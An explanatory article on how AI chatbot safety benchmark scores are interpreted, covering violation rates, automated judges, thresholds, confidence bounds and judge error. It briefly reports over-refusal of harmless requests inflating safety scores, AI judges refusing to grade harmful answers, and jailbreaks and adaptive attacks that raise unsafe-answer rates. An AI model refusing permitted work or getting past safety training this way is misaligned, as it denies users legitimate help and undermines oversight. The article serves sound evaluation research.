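# Reference points for AI safety scores: fixed thresholds, percentiles and the best available model

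## What a safety score is measured against

A safety benchmark for AI chat systems is a set of test prompts and rules for judging the answers. Many of the prompts ask for help with something dangerous or illegal, such as running a scam or building a weapon. The score is usually the percentage of answers that break the rules. Companies that train models, companies that build products on them and standards bodies can all use these scores, but they have to work out what a given percentage means.

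Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* that a score of 5% unsafe answers does not by itself show whether a system carries a low or a high risk. Version 0.5 was the first safety benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academic researchers that builds tests for AI systems. In the paper's results, the models used for comparison gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the prompts about indiscriminate weapons and 3.0% of the prompts about sex-related crimes. A system with 5% in both categories would therefore have about 17 times the comparison rate for weapons, but less than twice the comparison rate for sex-related crimes.

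A reference point is what a reader compares a score with to interpret it. One option is the best available model, but "best" can mean safest or most capable, and these may be different models. MLCommons has used both meanings. Vidgen and colleagues chose their candidates for comparison by general performance across many tasks, which measures capability. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor benchmark, which bases its reference point on the small open models with the best safety scores.

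### The violation rate, the system under test and the judge

The violation rate is the share of a system's responses to the test prompts that break the test's safety rules:

violation rate = violating responses ÷ all responses × 100%

Lower is safer. A system that gives 600 violating answers to 12,000 prompts has a violation rate of 5%.

The rate is calculated only from test prompts, which are written to see whether the system will misbehave, so it depends heavily on how effective those prompts are at causing misbehavior. Ghosh and colleagues report a preliminary study in which the testing company PRISM Eval adapted its prompts step by step to the system it was attacking, raising their effectiveness from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. A benchmark with a fixed list of prompts gives only one value in that range.

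For the same reason, a violation rate is a poor estimate of how often ordinary users will see a harmful answer. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 of them (79%) relied mainly or wholly on such yes-or-no proportions. They advise calling the result an observed frequency, because readers may assume that a "probability" applies to everyday use. As a rough correction, they propose multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real queries that concern the topic.

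The figures for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, show how much difference it can make to weight test failures by how often each topic comes up in real use. The model refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity, so its failure rate was about twice as high for hate. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, self-harm accounted for about 0.05% of queries and hate for about 0.14%. Multiplying each topic's failure rate by its share of queries gives an estimated exposure of roughly 1 query in 100,000 for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate, a gap of about sixfold before rounding. The method is crude because it counts every answer that is not a refusal as a failure and assumes that ordinary users phrase their requests much as testers do.

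The percentage also leaves out severity and usefulness. An insult and usable instructions for a nerve agent each count as one violation, and only 36 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguished levels of harm. A system that declined every request would have a violation rate of 0%, and a milder tendency to decline harmless requests, known as over-refusal, can also improve a safety score without making the model safer in use. The v0.5 benchmark included 5,040 benign prompts among its 43,090, but the working group lacked the resources to check whether models wrongly refused them. Incompetence can also make a model look safe, as Ghosh and colleagues found in a pilot test of models that read images, where some open systems had misunderstood the request.

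The system under test is the model or product that receives the score, including any filters it ships with. What counts as part of the system varies between tests. Vidgen and colleagues left safety filters and safety-minded system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) out of v0.5 for simplicity. Ghosh and colleagues reached some systems through an API, which gives access to a model running on the developer's computers. The developer may have added safeguards there that a downloaded model lacks. Truong and Koyejo (2025) point out in *AI Measurement Science* that benchmarks for agents usually score a model together with its scaffold, the surrounding software that handles tools and recovers from errors, so the score partly reflects the scaffold. A score is valid for the combination that was tested. Under the v0.5 rules, a publisher who adds a new system prompt to a tested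 model must present the resulting system as untested.

A judge, either a person or an automated classifier, also has to decide which answers are violations. In v0.5 the judge was LlamaGuard, a classifier built on Meta's Llama 2 model, and it flagged 27,045 of 560,170 answers as unsafe, or 4.8%. Three human annotators then labelled a sample. By majority vote, they confirmed 358 of 660 flagged answers as unsafe and found 88 unsafe answers among 660 that LlamaGuard had passed. A judge's false-unsafe rate is how often it labels a safe answer unsafe, and its false-safe rate is how often it labels an unsafe answer safe. Every violation rate depends on the judge, so changing the judge can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

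### Kinds of reference point

The MLCommons working group considered dozens of proposals for turning percentages into grades. Vidgen and colleagues sort them into three types: fixed cutoffs, ranks among the tested systems, and comparison with a chosen model. There are more reference points than these three, and each suits a different question.

| Reference point | What the score is set beside | Question |
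|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | A stated number that does not depend on how other systems score | Does the system meet the pass mark? |
| Ceiling of the test | The best score the test can record, even for a perfect system | How much improvement can the test still detect? |
| Percentile in a population | The scores of a stated group of systems | What share of the group does the system outperform? |
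| Named reference system | The score of one chosen model, or of a composite of models | How many times the reference's violation rate does the system have? |
| Safest available model | The lowest violation rate among the models compared | How far is the system from the safest result on record? |
| Developer's previous model | The score of the model it replaces | Did the new release become safer? |
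| Human performance | The violation rate of people who do the same task | Would a person in this role do better? |
| World without AI | The harm that would occur if no such system existed | How much harm does the system add? |

The same safety score can be good by one reference point and poor by another. A system with a violation rate of 5% may meet a threshold of 10%, rank last in a group of twenty and still improve on a predecessor that scored 9%. A seller could truthfully report that the system met the threshold and improved on its predecessor, and leave out its rank.

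A comparison with the world without AI differs in kind from the other seven. Nobody in that world takes the test, so there is no second violation rate to compare. The comparison instead requires estimates of actual harm with and without the system. The difference between them is one form of what policy writers call marginal risk. A benchmark can provide some of the evidence for these estimates, but not all of it.

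### Norm-referenced and criterion-referenced scores

Educational testers faced the same problem decades earlier. In a 1963 article in *American Psychologist*, Robert Glaser, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, distinguished norm-referenced readings of a score, which compare the test taker with other test takers, from criterion-referenced readings, which compare the test taker with a standard.

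In *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), an article for the educators' association ASCD, the testing specialist James Popham describes how the idea began. During the Second World War, Glaser tested trainees for bomber crews. Their scores varied widely, and percentiles were a convenient way to pick the strongest applicants for a limited number of places. He later worked on programmed instruction, in which students must complete each small step correctly before moving to the next. This method often worked so well that nearly everyone scored close to the top. A student's rank then gave almost no information, so Glaser needed another way to interpret the scores.

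Popham's example is a spelling test drawn from a list of 250 difficult words. A criterion-referenced interpretation of a 90% score is that the student has mastered about 90% of the list. A norm-referenced interpretation compares the student with the others who took the test, so the same score might be at the 30th, 78th or 98th percentile. The percentile would help a school decide who most needs extra lessons, but it would not show whether the student can spell the words.

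The labels "norm-referenced" and "criterion-referenced" therefore describe interpretations rather than tests, as Popham insists. The same violation rate can be interpreted either way. A percentile, a ratio to a named reference system, the distance from the safest model and the change since the previous model are all norm-referenced. A fixed threshold is criterion-referenced, as long as its value doesn't depend on other systems' scores. Human performance can be used either way, as the score of one more test taker or as a standard of care that a product must reach. Benchmarks can also combine the two. AILuminate reserves its top grade for systems below a fixed violation rate and bases its lower grades on a ratio to a reference system.

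*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) explains that comparing two systems' scores doesn't show whether either system is good in absolute terms. If one system scores 80% on a test and another 50%, the first is probably better, but both may be poor because the test items may have been trivially easy. The same reasoning applies to safety scores. A violation rate of 1% against a rival's 4% is good evidence that the first system is safer on those prompts, but weak evidence that its rate will stay low on harder ones.

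Criterion-referenced readings have their own difficulty, which comes from an ambiguity in Glaser's article. *Comments on criterion-referenced testing* (Livingston, 1980) shows that Glaser defined the new measures as ones that depend on "an absolute standard of quality", but also asked for the tested behaviour to be specified. Later researchers stressed one idea or the other and answered the same technical questions differently. Popham argues that a criterion should mean the domain, a clearly described body of skill or knowledge, and that treating it as a required level of performance adds little clarity.

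To interpret a safety score, a user needs to know both the level, such as "below 1%" unsafe answers, and the domain in which it was measured. AILuminate covers 12 categories of hazard, tested in single exchanges of one prompt and one response. It excludes expert attackers who adapt their methods to a specific model, and Ghosh and colleagues expect such attackers to get a substantially higher rate of unsafe answers. A pass mark of 1% that is reassuring for a general chatbot with ordinary users would therefore be a weak guarantee for a system that determined experts will attack.

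### Ranking, release and progress

Ghosh and colleagues want their top-level grade to help non-specialists answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to release or buy a system. They also expect organisations to track their own progress over time. A reference point has to meet different requirements for ranking products, deciding on release and tracking progress.

Ranking depends least on the reference point. A buyer choosing between two chatbots needs to know which has the lower violation rate on the same prompts, under the same judge, and whether the gap is larger than the error. Dividing both rates by a reference system's score makes the result easier to read but doesn't change the order.

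A release decision needs a threshold for acceptable safety. A ranking does not provide one, because the safest of five products may still be too dangerous to release, and the least safe may be harmless enough for its purpose. Vidgen and colleagues note that an assistant in a doctor's office and a tool for creative writers need very different standards. The right threshold depends on who will use the system, how serious the likely violations are and what happens if it is not released, so the decision has to take these into account as well as the violation rate.

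Measuring progress over time requires keeping the test the same. New prompts, a new judge or a new reference system can each change a score even if the model hasn't changed. If a model's failure rate stays at 1% while its reference system's rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, the ratio between them doubles, and a reader who sees only the ratio may conclude that the model has become worse. Vidgen and colleagues require publishers to state which version of the test they used and to label results from withdrawn versions as obsolete. These rules prevent false comparisons between versions, but they also interrupt the record of progress unless someone runs the old models again on the new version.

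### Five invented models

An invented example lets us apply the different reference points to the same data. Five models each answer the same 12,000 prompts once, and one judge labels all the answers.

| Model | Violating responses | Violation rate | Small open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 0.2% | No |
| B | 60 | 0.5% | No |
| C | 96 | 0.8% | Yes |
| D | 240 | 2% | Yes |
| E | 840 | 7% | Yes |

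Model A is the safest of the five, and model C is the safest of the three small open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A and B differ by only 36 answers out of 12,000, as do B and C, while D and E differ by 600. The data do not show which model is the most capable, how many harmless requests each one refused, or how serious its violations were.

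## Fixed thresholds and where their numbers come from

In the invented example, models A, B and C would pass a fixed threshold of 1%, while D and E would fail. All five would fail a threshold of 0.1%. The test results are the same, so the outcome depends on how someone chose the threshold. They may have worked backwards from an amount of harm that seemed tolerable, taken a small fraction of a risk that people already live with, asked a panel of experts, or adopted a number already used elsewhere.

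### Working backwards from tolerable harm

To connect a violation rate with harm, a developer has to turn it into a count. Suppose that a chatbot receives a million hazardous requests a day and has a violation rate of 0.1% on them. It then gives 1,000 violating responses a day, or 365,000 a year. Multiplying the count by the average harm that follows from a violating response gives the expected harm:

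expected harm = violation rate × hazardous requests × average harm per violating response

A developer who has decided how much harm is tolerable can solve the same equation for the violation rate:

threshold = tolerable harm ÷ (hazardous requests × average harm per violating response)

The average harm is the hardest part to estimate. Suppose the developer will tolerate one serious incident a year. If one violating response in 100,000 leads to an incident, the threshold for this chatbot is about 0.027%. If one in 1,000 does, the threshold is a hundred times stricter, at 0.00027%. A safety benchmark provides no evidence about which rate is closer to the truth.

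Yu and colleagues used a real case to show the steps between a failure rate and a loss. They estimated the yearly copyright liability of a medium-sized platform that runs GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, when users send it jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

| Input | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on copyright requests inside jailbreaks | 0.6% | HarmBench, a safety benchmark |
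| Share of all queries that are such requests | About 1% | Share of WildChat interactions with well-known jailbreak patterns |
| Queries per year | 3.65 million | 1,000 daily users with 10 queries each |
| Share of infringements that lead to a lawsuit | About 0.2% | 3,944 US federal cases a year against some 2 million takedown notices |
| Loss per lawsuit | $31,591 | Typical statutory damages in US cases, 2011–2020 |

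The product is $10,000 a year to the nearest power of ten. Only the first row comes from the benchmark. The second row is the weakest, because Yu and colleagues had no figure for how many jailbreaks concern copyright and used the share of all jailbreaks instead. With the failure rate still at 0.6%, awards near the top of the observed range, about $2.9 million, would raise the estimate about a hundredfold, and a platform with a million daily users would raise it a thousandfold.

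Two products can therefore have the same violation rate but very different consequences. In a test of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below a "good" standard in 12.5% of cases involving a suicide attempt with injury. They estimated that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times as large, mainly because they assumed that it reached 59% of the teenagers concerned and Claude Sonnet 5 only 3%. They estimated exposure and did not observe actual harm.

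A threshold from this calculation is valid for one product at one scale. If the number of hazardous requests grows tenfold, the threshold has to fall to a tenth of its value to keep the expected harm constant. Banerjee and Raju (2026) point out more generally in *CENTRY* that risk, defined as expected harm over a period, depends on how and where people use a system as well as on the model. The equation also assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of violations. Yu and colleagues doubt this for extremism, where twice as many failures may cause far more than twice the harm.

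### Taking a fraction of the background risk

The calculation above does not determine how much harm is tolerable. In a 1986 policy statement, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided this for reactors by comparing their risks with the other risks of everyday life. Its principle was that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the life or health of the people around it. It then set two numerical goals. An average person's risk of dying promptly from an accident at a nearby reactor should not exceed 0.1% of that person's risk of dying in all other accidents, and the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from other causes.

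The ordinary accident risk is about 5 deaths per 10,000 people a year, so the goal for prompt deaths is about 5 per 10 million. This goal is easy to defend to the public, because it is hard to call a risk significant when it is a thousand times smaller than one people already face. The choice of 0.1% is still a judgement, and the commission could have chosen 1% or 0.01% on the same principle.

AILuminate's top grade also uses a figure of 0.1%, but as a share of test responses rather than a share of deaths, as in the nuclear goal. Converting a limit on deaths into a limit on violating responses would require the same estimates of exposure and harm as before.

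Background risk is also a poor guide when it is very high or very low. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends stating any increase in risk in absolute terms, because the same percentage can mean very different numbers of deaths. A 5% rise in fatal heart attacks would mean far more deaths than a 5% rise in fatal shark attacks. A limit of 0.1% of background risk could allow a large number of victims for online fraud, which is common. For biological attacks, which are very rare, the same limit could be too low for anyone to measure whether a system met it. It is also unclear whether background risk should include the risk from AI systems already in use.

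### Asking experts: the Angoff method

Examination boards often have to set a pass mark without any data on harm. One common procedure comes from William Angoff, an American testing specialist, who described it in 1971. It works as follows:

1. A panel of experts agrees on a description of the borderline candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass.
2. For each question, each expert estimates the probability that a borderline candidate would answer correctly.
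3. Each expert's estimates are added up, giving the score that this expert would expect from the borderline candidate.
4. The average of these expected scores across the panel becomes the pass mark.

Many panels then look at how real candidates performed, discuss their disagreements and estimate again.

To adapt the method to a safety test, each panel member would imagine a system that is only just acceptable and estimate the probability that it would violate the rules on each prompt. Suppose three experts do this for 12,000 prompts, and their estimates add up to 6, 12 and 60 violations. The average is 26, which gives a threshold of about 0.22%, while the median is 12, which gives 0.1%. The most lenient expert more than doubles the threshold when the panel uses the average, and with rates this low, a small panel will often include someone who shifts the average that much.

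The method has an advantage over a single round number, because the pass mark depends on the prompts. Experts could allow some failures on ambiguous requests and none on requests for a nerve agent. Its weakness is that experts must judge how a borderline system would behave. Examiners have usually taught many students who barely passed, but nobody has comparable experience of AI systems that were barely safe enough. People also find it hard to tell a probability of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000, and the threshold depends on that difference.

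Experts can instead estimate the steps that lead to harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) does this for cyberattacks. Experts give a most likely value and a range for the number of attackers, the frequency of their attempts, the chance that each stage of an attack succeeds and the damage a successful attack causes. A computer simulation then combines these estimates into a distribution of yearly damage. This improves the estimate of the risk, but someone still has to decide how much damage is acceptable.

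### Convention and company frameworks

Koessler and colleagues reviewed risk thresholds in several industries and concluded that most regulators appeared to have copied theirs from other industries or countries. Many limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable frequency ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. Britain's limit for transporting dangerous substances is at the lenient end, and Switzerland's limit for fixed installations and tunnels is at the strict end. How well a borrowed limit is justified therefore depends on the reasons for choosing its source.

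Among AI companies, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has published some of the clearest numerical pass marks. A draft framework by xAI (2025), from February of that year, still had a placeholder, "X% (e.g. 15%)", for a test of practical virology skills on which expert virologists averaged 22.1%. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), published in August, set actual limits, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) kept them in December:

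- The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on an internal test that xAI developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.
- It had to be dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect since 30 June, contains neither number. xAI now applies acceptance criteria with a safety margin to each risk, considers other evidence such as expert attempts to break the model, and makes an "overall judgment".

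xAI did not derive either of the old limits from an estimate of harm. The December framework quotes California's legal definition of a catastrophic risk, which begins at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, but has no calculation that connects this to 1 in 20. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, a person who tried 14 restricted questions would have a better than even chance of getting at least one answer. At 0.1% it would take 693 attempts. Whether one answer would be enough to cause harm depends on the question, which the limit does not take into account.

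The limit on dishonesty is even harder to interpret. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with the catastrophic misalignment that the limit was meant to address. A stricter limit on the same test would not answer this objection. But outsiders with access to the test could have checked whether a model met a limit of 1 in 20, and they cannot check an overall judgement in the same way. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) uses to assess company policies, asks developers for "clear and measurable thresholds" of acceptable risk.

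Most other companies use capability thresholds instead. These are levels of ability, such as being able to give substantial help with a biological weapon, at which a developer must add safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published safety policies, and capability thresholds are among the elements these policies share. Google DeepMind (2025), for example, built its framework around "critical capability levels" and added a set of "tracked" levels in April 2026. Capability thresholds don't limit the violation rate. A model could refuse nearly every harmful request and still cross one, because anyone who got past the refusals could use the ability.

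### The case for risk thresholds

Capability thresholds don't specify how much harm is tolerable. Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI want companies to do so. They define a risk threshold as a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a company might decide that a release must not raise the probability of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a stated number of percentage points.

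They give five arguments for such limits. A risk threshold refers directly to harm to society, whereas a capability is only a proxy for it. Common units such as deaths or dollars let a company hold cyber and biological risks to the same standard. A threshold ties the risk estimate to a decision, so a company is less likely to produce the estimate and then ignore it. Setting the limit beforehand makes it harder to argue afterwards that whatever risk was found is acceptable. Finally, a regulator who limits the risk does not have to prescribe particular safeguards, which may soon be out of date.

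*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) also places the choice of criteria in the planning stage, before anyone identifies or analyses the risks. This timing matters for the fourth argument.

Koessler and colleagues also discuss four objections:

- Estimates of AI risk are unreliable, because there are few past incidents to learn from and the worst outcomes are rare or unforeseen.
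- A general-purpose technology has more uses than its developer can foresee or take responsibility for. They reply that regulators can specify which effects count.
- Companies have an incentive to produce low estimates. Outside assessors could help, as could asking different people to estimate different steps of a scenario.
- Choosing an acceptable level means putting a value on human lives and on future generations. Companies already make these choices implicitly whenever they release a model.

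The first objection is the most serious, and Koessler and colleagues accept that it is currently the main limitation. They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. A risk threshold should only inform a decision. Crossing one might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests. A company could also leave a capability threshold unchanged despite an unfavourable risk estimate, if it had good reason to distrust the estimate or if the capability had large benefits. This flexibility is sensible while estimates are poor, but it also allows some of the motivated reasoning that the threshold was supposed to prevent.

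Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend adding a margin of safety for the same reason. They warn that an estimate for a rare or new kind of catastrophe may produce a very broad range instead of a clear line. If that range includes the threshold, the company has to decide for itself how cautious to be.

Whoever sets a threshold must also specify which harms it covers. American regulators once limited the risk from each of three dangers of a rocket launch (debris, toxic release and blast) to 30 in a million, and later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. This barely changed the total risk allowed, but it lets one danger account for all of it. An overall limit on a safety benchmark likewise allows all the violations to fall in one category. If a test has 1,000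 prompts in each of 12 hazard categories, a system with 12 violations has an overall rate of 0.1%, even if all 12 are in one category, where its rate is 1.2%.

### What a test can prove

Whatever the source of a threshold, a test has to show that a system meets it. A test uses a sample of prompts, so the observed violation rate can differ from the true rate, which is the rate over all the prompts the tester could have drawn from the same source. The simplest case is a test with no violations.

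Let p be the true violation rate and n the number of prompts. If the prompts are independent, the probability that a system gets through all of them without a violation is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest true rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this probability to 5% and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small rates, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

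p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a system produces no violations on 3,000 independent prompts, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.1% on its true violation rate, at 95% confidence. A system with a true rate of 0.1% or more would have at most a 5% chance of that result. The bound assumes that the judge labelled every response correctly.

| Threshold | Prompts needed with no violations | Violating responses per million hazardous requests at the threshold |
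|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 50,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 100 |
| 0.0001% | 3,000,000 | 1 |

Testing alone cannot verify very low failure thresholds. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues convert this to one such failure in 114,155 aircraft years. By the rule of three, a direct test would need three billion flight hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Aircraft makers therefore have to support the claim that they meet the requirement by analysing the design and its components.

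When a system has some violations, as most will, the calculation uses the whole distribution of possible counts. On 12,000 independent prompts, a system with a true rate of 0.1% has 12 violations on average. It has 6 or fewer about 4.6% of the time and 7 or fewer about 9%. A result of 6 or fewer is therefore evidence at 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.1%, but 7 is not.

A tester who simply compares the observed rate with a limit of 0.1% would also accept 12 violations. The true rate could then be as high as 0.16% at the same level of confidence. Under the stricter rule, however, a system with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would fail about 39% of the time by having more than 6 violations. The choice between the rules depends on whether it is worse to release an unsafe system or to hold back a safe one. A larger test reduces both errors. With 120,000 prompts the stricter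 rule would allow about 100 violations, and the system with a rate of 0.05% would almost always pass.

A threshold should therefore specify a sample size and a rule for handling chance variation. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks and found some acknowledgement of uncertainty in 198, usually in a disclaimer, but the typical benchmark gave a single figure without a confidence interval.

### Dependent prompts

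All these calculations assume that each prompt provides separate evidence. Test writers often produce many prompts by rewording one scenario or putting different requests into the same template, and a system that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Suppose the 3,000 prompts are 300 scenarios in 10 wordings each. If a system responds the same way to all 10 wordings of each scenario, the test has only 300 independent results. With no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate rises from 0.1% to 1%.

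Real systems are usually somewhere between these extremes. Survey statisticians use an approximation for this situation:

effective number of prompts = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of wordings per scenario and r is the correlation between results for two wordings of the same scenario. With 10 wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 prompts provide as much information as about 545 independent ones, and a test with no failures gives an upper bound of about 0.55% on the failure rate.

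With the same wordings and correlation, the 12,000-prompt test is equivalent to about 2,180 independent prompts. Even with no violations, the upper bound would be about 0.14%, so a result of 6 violations could not show that the rate is below 0.1%. A tester can avoid most of this loss of precision by using each scenario only once. If that is too expensive, the tester should report the number of scenarios as well as prompts, and treat all wordings of a scenario as one group when calculating the confidence interval.

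## Test ceilings, saturation and judge error

The rule of three assumes the judge labels every response correctly. Real judges sometimes flag safe responses, so even a system that never breaks the rules can have a measured violation rate above zero. That rate is the test's ceiling, the score a perfect system would get on average. If the pass mark is stricter than the ceiling, a system can meet it only by luck.

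### How judge errors change the score

Let p be the true violation rate, m the judge's false-safe rate and f its false-unsafe rate. The judge catches a share 1 − m of the real violations and wrongly flags a share f of the safe responses, so on average

observed rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

For a perfect system, p is zero and the observed rate is f. If f is 1%, the judge will flag about 120 of a perfect system's 12,000 responses, while a pass mark of 0.1% allows 12.

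Suppose the rates of the five invented models are their true rates, and the judge has a false-unsafe rate of 1% and a false-safe rate of 20%:

| System | True violation rate | Expected observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect system | 0% | 1.00% |
| A | 0.2% | 1.16% |
| B | 0.5% | 1.40% |
| C | 0.8% | 1.63% |
| D | 2% | 2.58% |
| E | 7% | 6.53% |

Models A, B and C all have true violation rates below 1%, but they would fail a 1% threshold with this judge. Model E looks slightly safer than it is because the judge misses more of its violations than it falsely flags. The order of the models stays the same, but the ratio of E's rate to A's falls from 35 to less than 6 when measured by this judge, so dividing one rate by another does not cancel the errors.

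A tester who knows both error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

p = (observed rate − f) ÷ (1 − m − f)

Near the ceiling, this correction is very sensitive to errors in f. Model A's observed rate of 1.16% gives a true rate of 0.2% if f is exactly 1%, about 0.33% if f is 0.9%, and about 0.07% if f is 1.1%. Overestimating f by a tenth of a percentage point would therefore make model A appear to meet a 0.1% pass mark that it fails.

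The error rates may also differ between systems. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues found that some AI judges refuse to grade harmful text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned a usable grade for only 72.8% of the answers that DBRX-Instruct, a weak model, gave on a hard test. GPT-4o graded all of them, and Llama 3.1 405B graded 99.8%. Grading failed most often on the most harmful answers, so discarding the ungraded ones would make the worst systems look better. Kaiyom and colleagues used GPT-4o and Llama as judges and averaged their scores, which reduces the effect of one judge's mistakes but not of mistakes that both make.

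### Estimating the ceiling

The most direct way to estimate the ceiling is to give the judge responses that people have confirmed as safe and count how many it flags. By the rule of three, 3,000 such responses without a false alarm would show that f is below 0.1%. The responses should resemble those of the systems under test, because a judge is much more likely to mislabel a careful answer to a question about drug doses than a flat refusal.

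Testers can also have people relabel samples of the answers that the judge flagged and the answers that it passed. In the v0.5 benchmark from MLCommons, where LlamaGuard flagged 4.8% of answers, people judged 358 of 660 flagged answers and 88 of 660 passed ones to be unsafe. If both samples were representative, 1,000 answers would divide roughly as follows:

| | Unsafe according to people | Safe according to people |
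|---|---|---|
| Flagged by LlamaGuard | 26 | 22 |
| Passed by LlamaGuard | 127 | 825 |

The false-unsafe rate is then 22 out of 847, or 2.6%, and the false-safe rate is 127 out of 153, or 83%. The true violation rate would be about 15%, three times the reported 4.8%, and a system with no violations would still have scored 2.6%. These estimates are rough because they depend on how the samples were drawn, but they show why a tester needs to relabel passed answers as well as flagged ones. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* still lists evaluator errors as a source of "substantial uncertainty" in its current grades.

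Human labels contain errors too. Suppose three annotators each independently mislabel 5% of safe answers. Their majority vote will be wrong on about 0.7% of them, which is still seven times a pass mark of 0.1%. If some answers are ambiguous enough to mislead everyone, the errors are not independent and a majority vote helps less.

Agreement between annotators gives an idea of how large this problem is, but the raw percentage can mislead when violations are rare. Two people who each flag 2% of answers at random will agree about 96% of the time. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa, for larger groups, correct for this:

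kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, had five reviewers check the BBQ bias benchmark for 196 measures that make a benchmark more reliable. All five agreed on 117. Any two reviewers agreed about 79% of the time on average, but kappa was only 0.53, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The reviewers were assessing a benchmark's documentation, which may be harder or easier than labelling chatbot answers.

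Faulty test items lower the ceiling further. An item is faulty if a perfect system would lose the mark, for example because the answer key is wrong or the scorer can't recognise a correct answer. If the pass mark allows a failure rate of 0.1%, twelve faulty items in a test of 12,000 use up the whole allowance. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked for scoring faults by comparing their results on 14 benchmarks with earlier results for the same three models. The order of the models changed on four benchmarks of general ability. On these, the scorer accepted only exact matches to the answer key, so a model could lose marks for its wording. The researchers excluded all four benchmarks.

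### The floor, and an audit of R-Judge

A test also has a floor, the score a system can get without the ability or behaviour being tested. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a high floor in R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and decides whether each is unsafe. The version they audited has 571 records, 52.7% of them unsafe.

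R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1, and its precision equals the share of unsafe records in the test, π. Its F1 score is therefore

F1 = 2π ÷ (1 + π) = 0.690

Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored between 0.30 and 0.57, lower than a program that always answers "unsafe", although all five could tell safe and unsafe records apart to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly cleared 97% of the harmless records, more than any other model, but scored only 0.702. This problem comes from the scoring rule and would remain even if every record were labeled correctly. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, gives the always-"unsafe"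 program only 0.5.

### Normalised scores

With a floor and a ceiling, a tester can report how much of the available range a system has covered:

normalised score = (score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

o3-mini's normalised F1 score is about 4%, with a floor of 0.690 and a ceiling of 1. Its balanced accuracy on the same answers was 0.76, which normalises to 52% with a floor of 0.5.

The choice of ceiling matters most for systems close to it. Consider a system that gives safe answers to 96% of prompts, on a test where the tester sets the floor at 80%, the score of an older model:

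| Ceiling | Basis | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Theoretical maximum | 80% |
| 99% | Measured judge error | 84% |
| 97% | Best score so far | 94% |

If a new model then scores 98%, the last figure falls to 89% even though the system has not changed. Using the best score so far as the ceiling also gives the leading model 100% by definition, however many violations it has.

For judge error alone, the natural floor is m, because a system that violated the rules every time would still have a share m of its answers labelled safe. The ceiling is 1 − f. Normalising with these values gives exactly 1 − p, the true share of safe answers. This is the same correction as before, and it is equally sensitive to errors in f.

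### Saturation

A test is saturated when the best systems score so close to its ceiling that it can no longer distinguish them. For example, if f is 1% on a test of 100 prompts and the judge's errors are independent, two perfect systems will get different scores about 69% of the time, and ranking them by those scores would reflect only the judge's mistakes.

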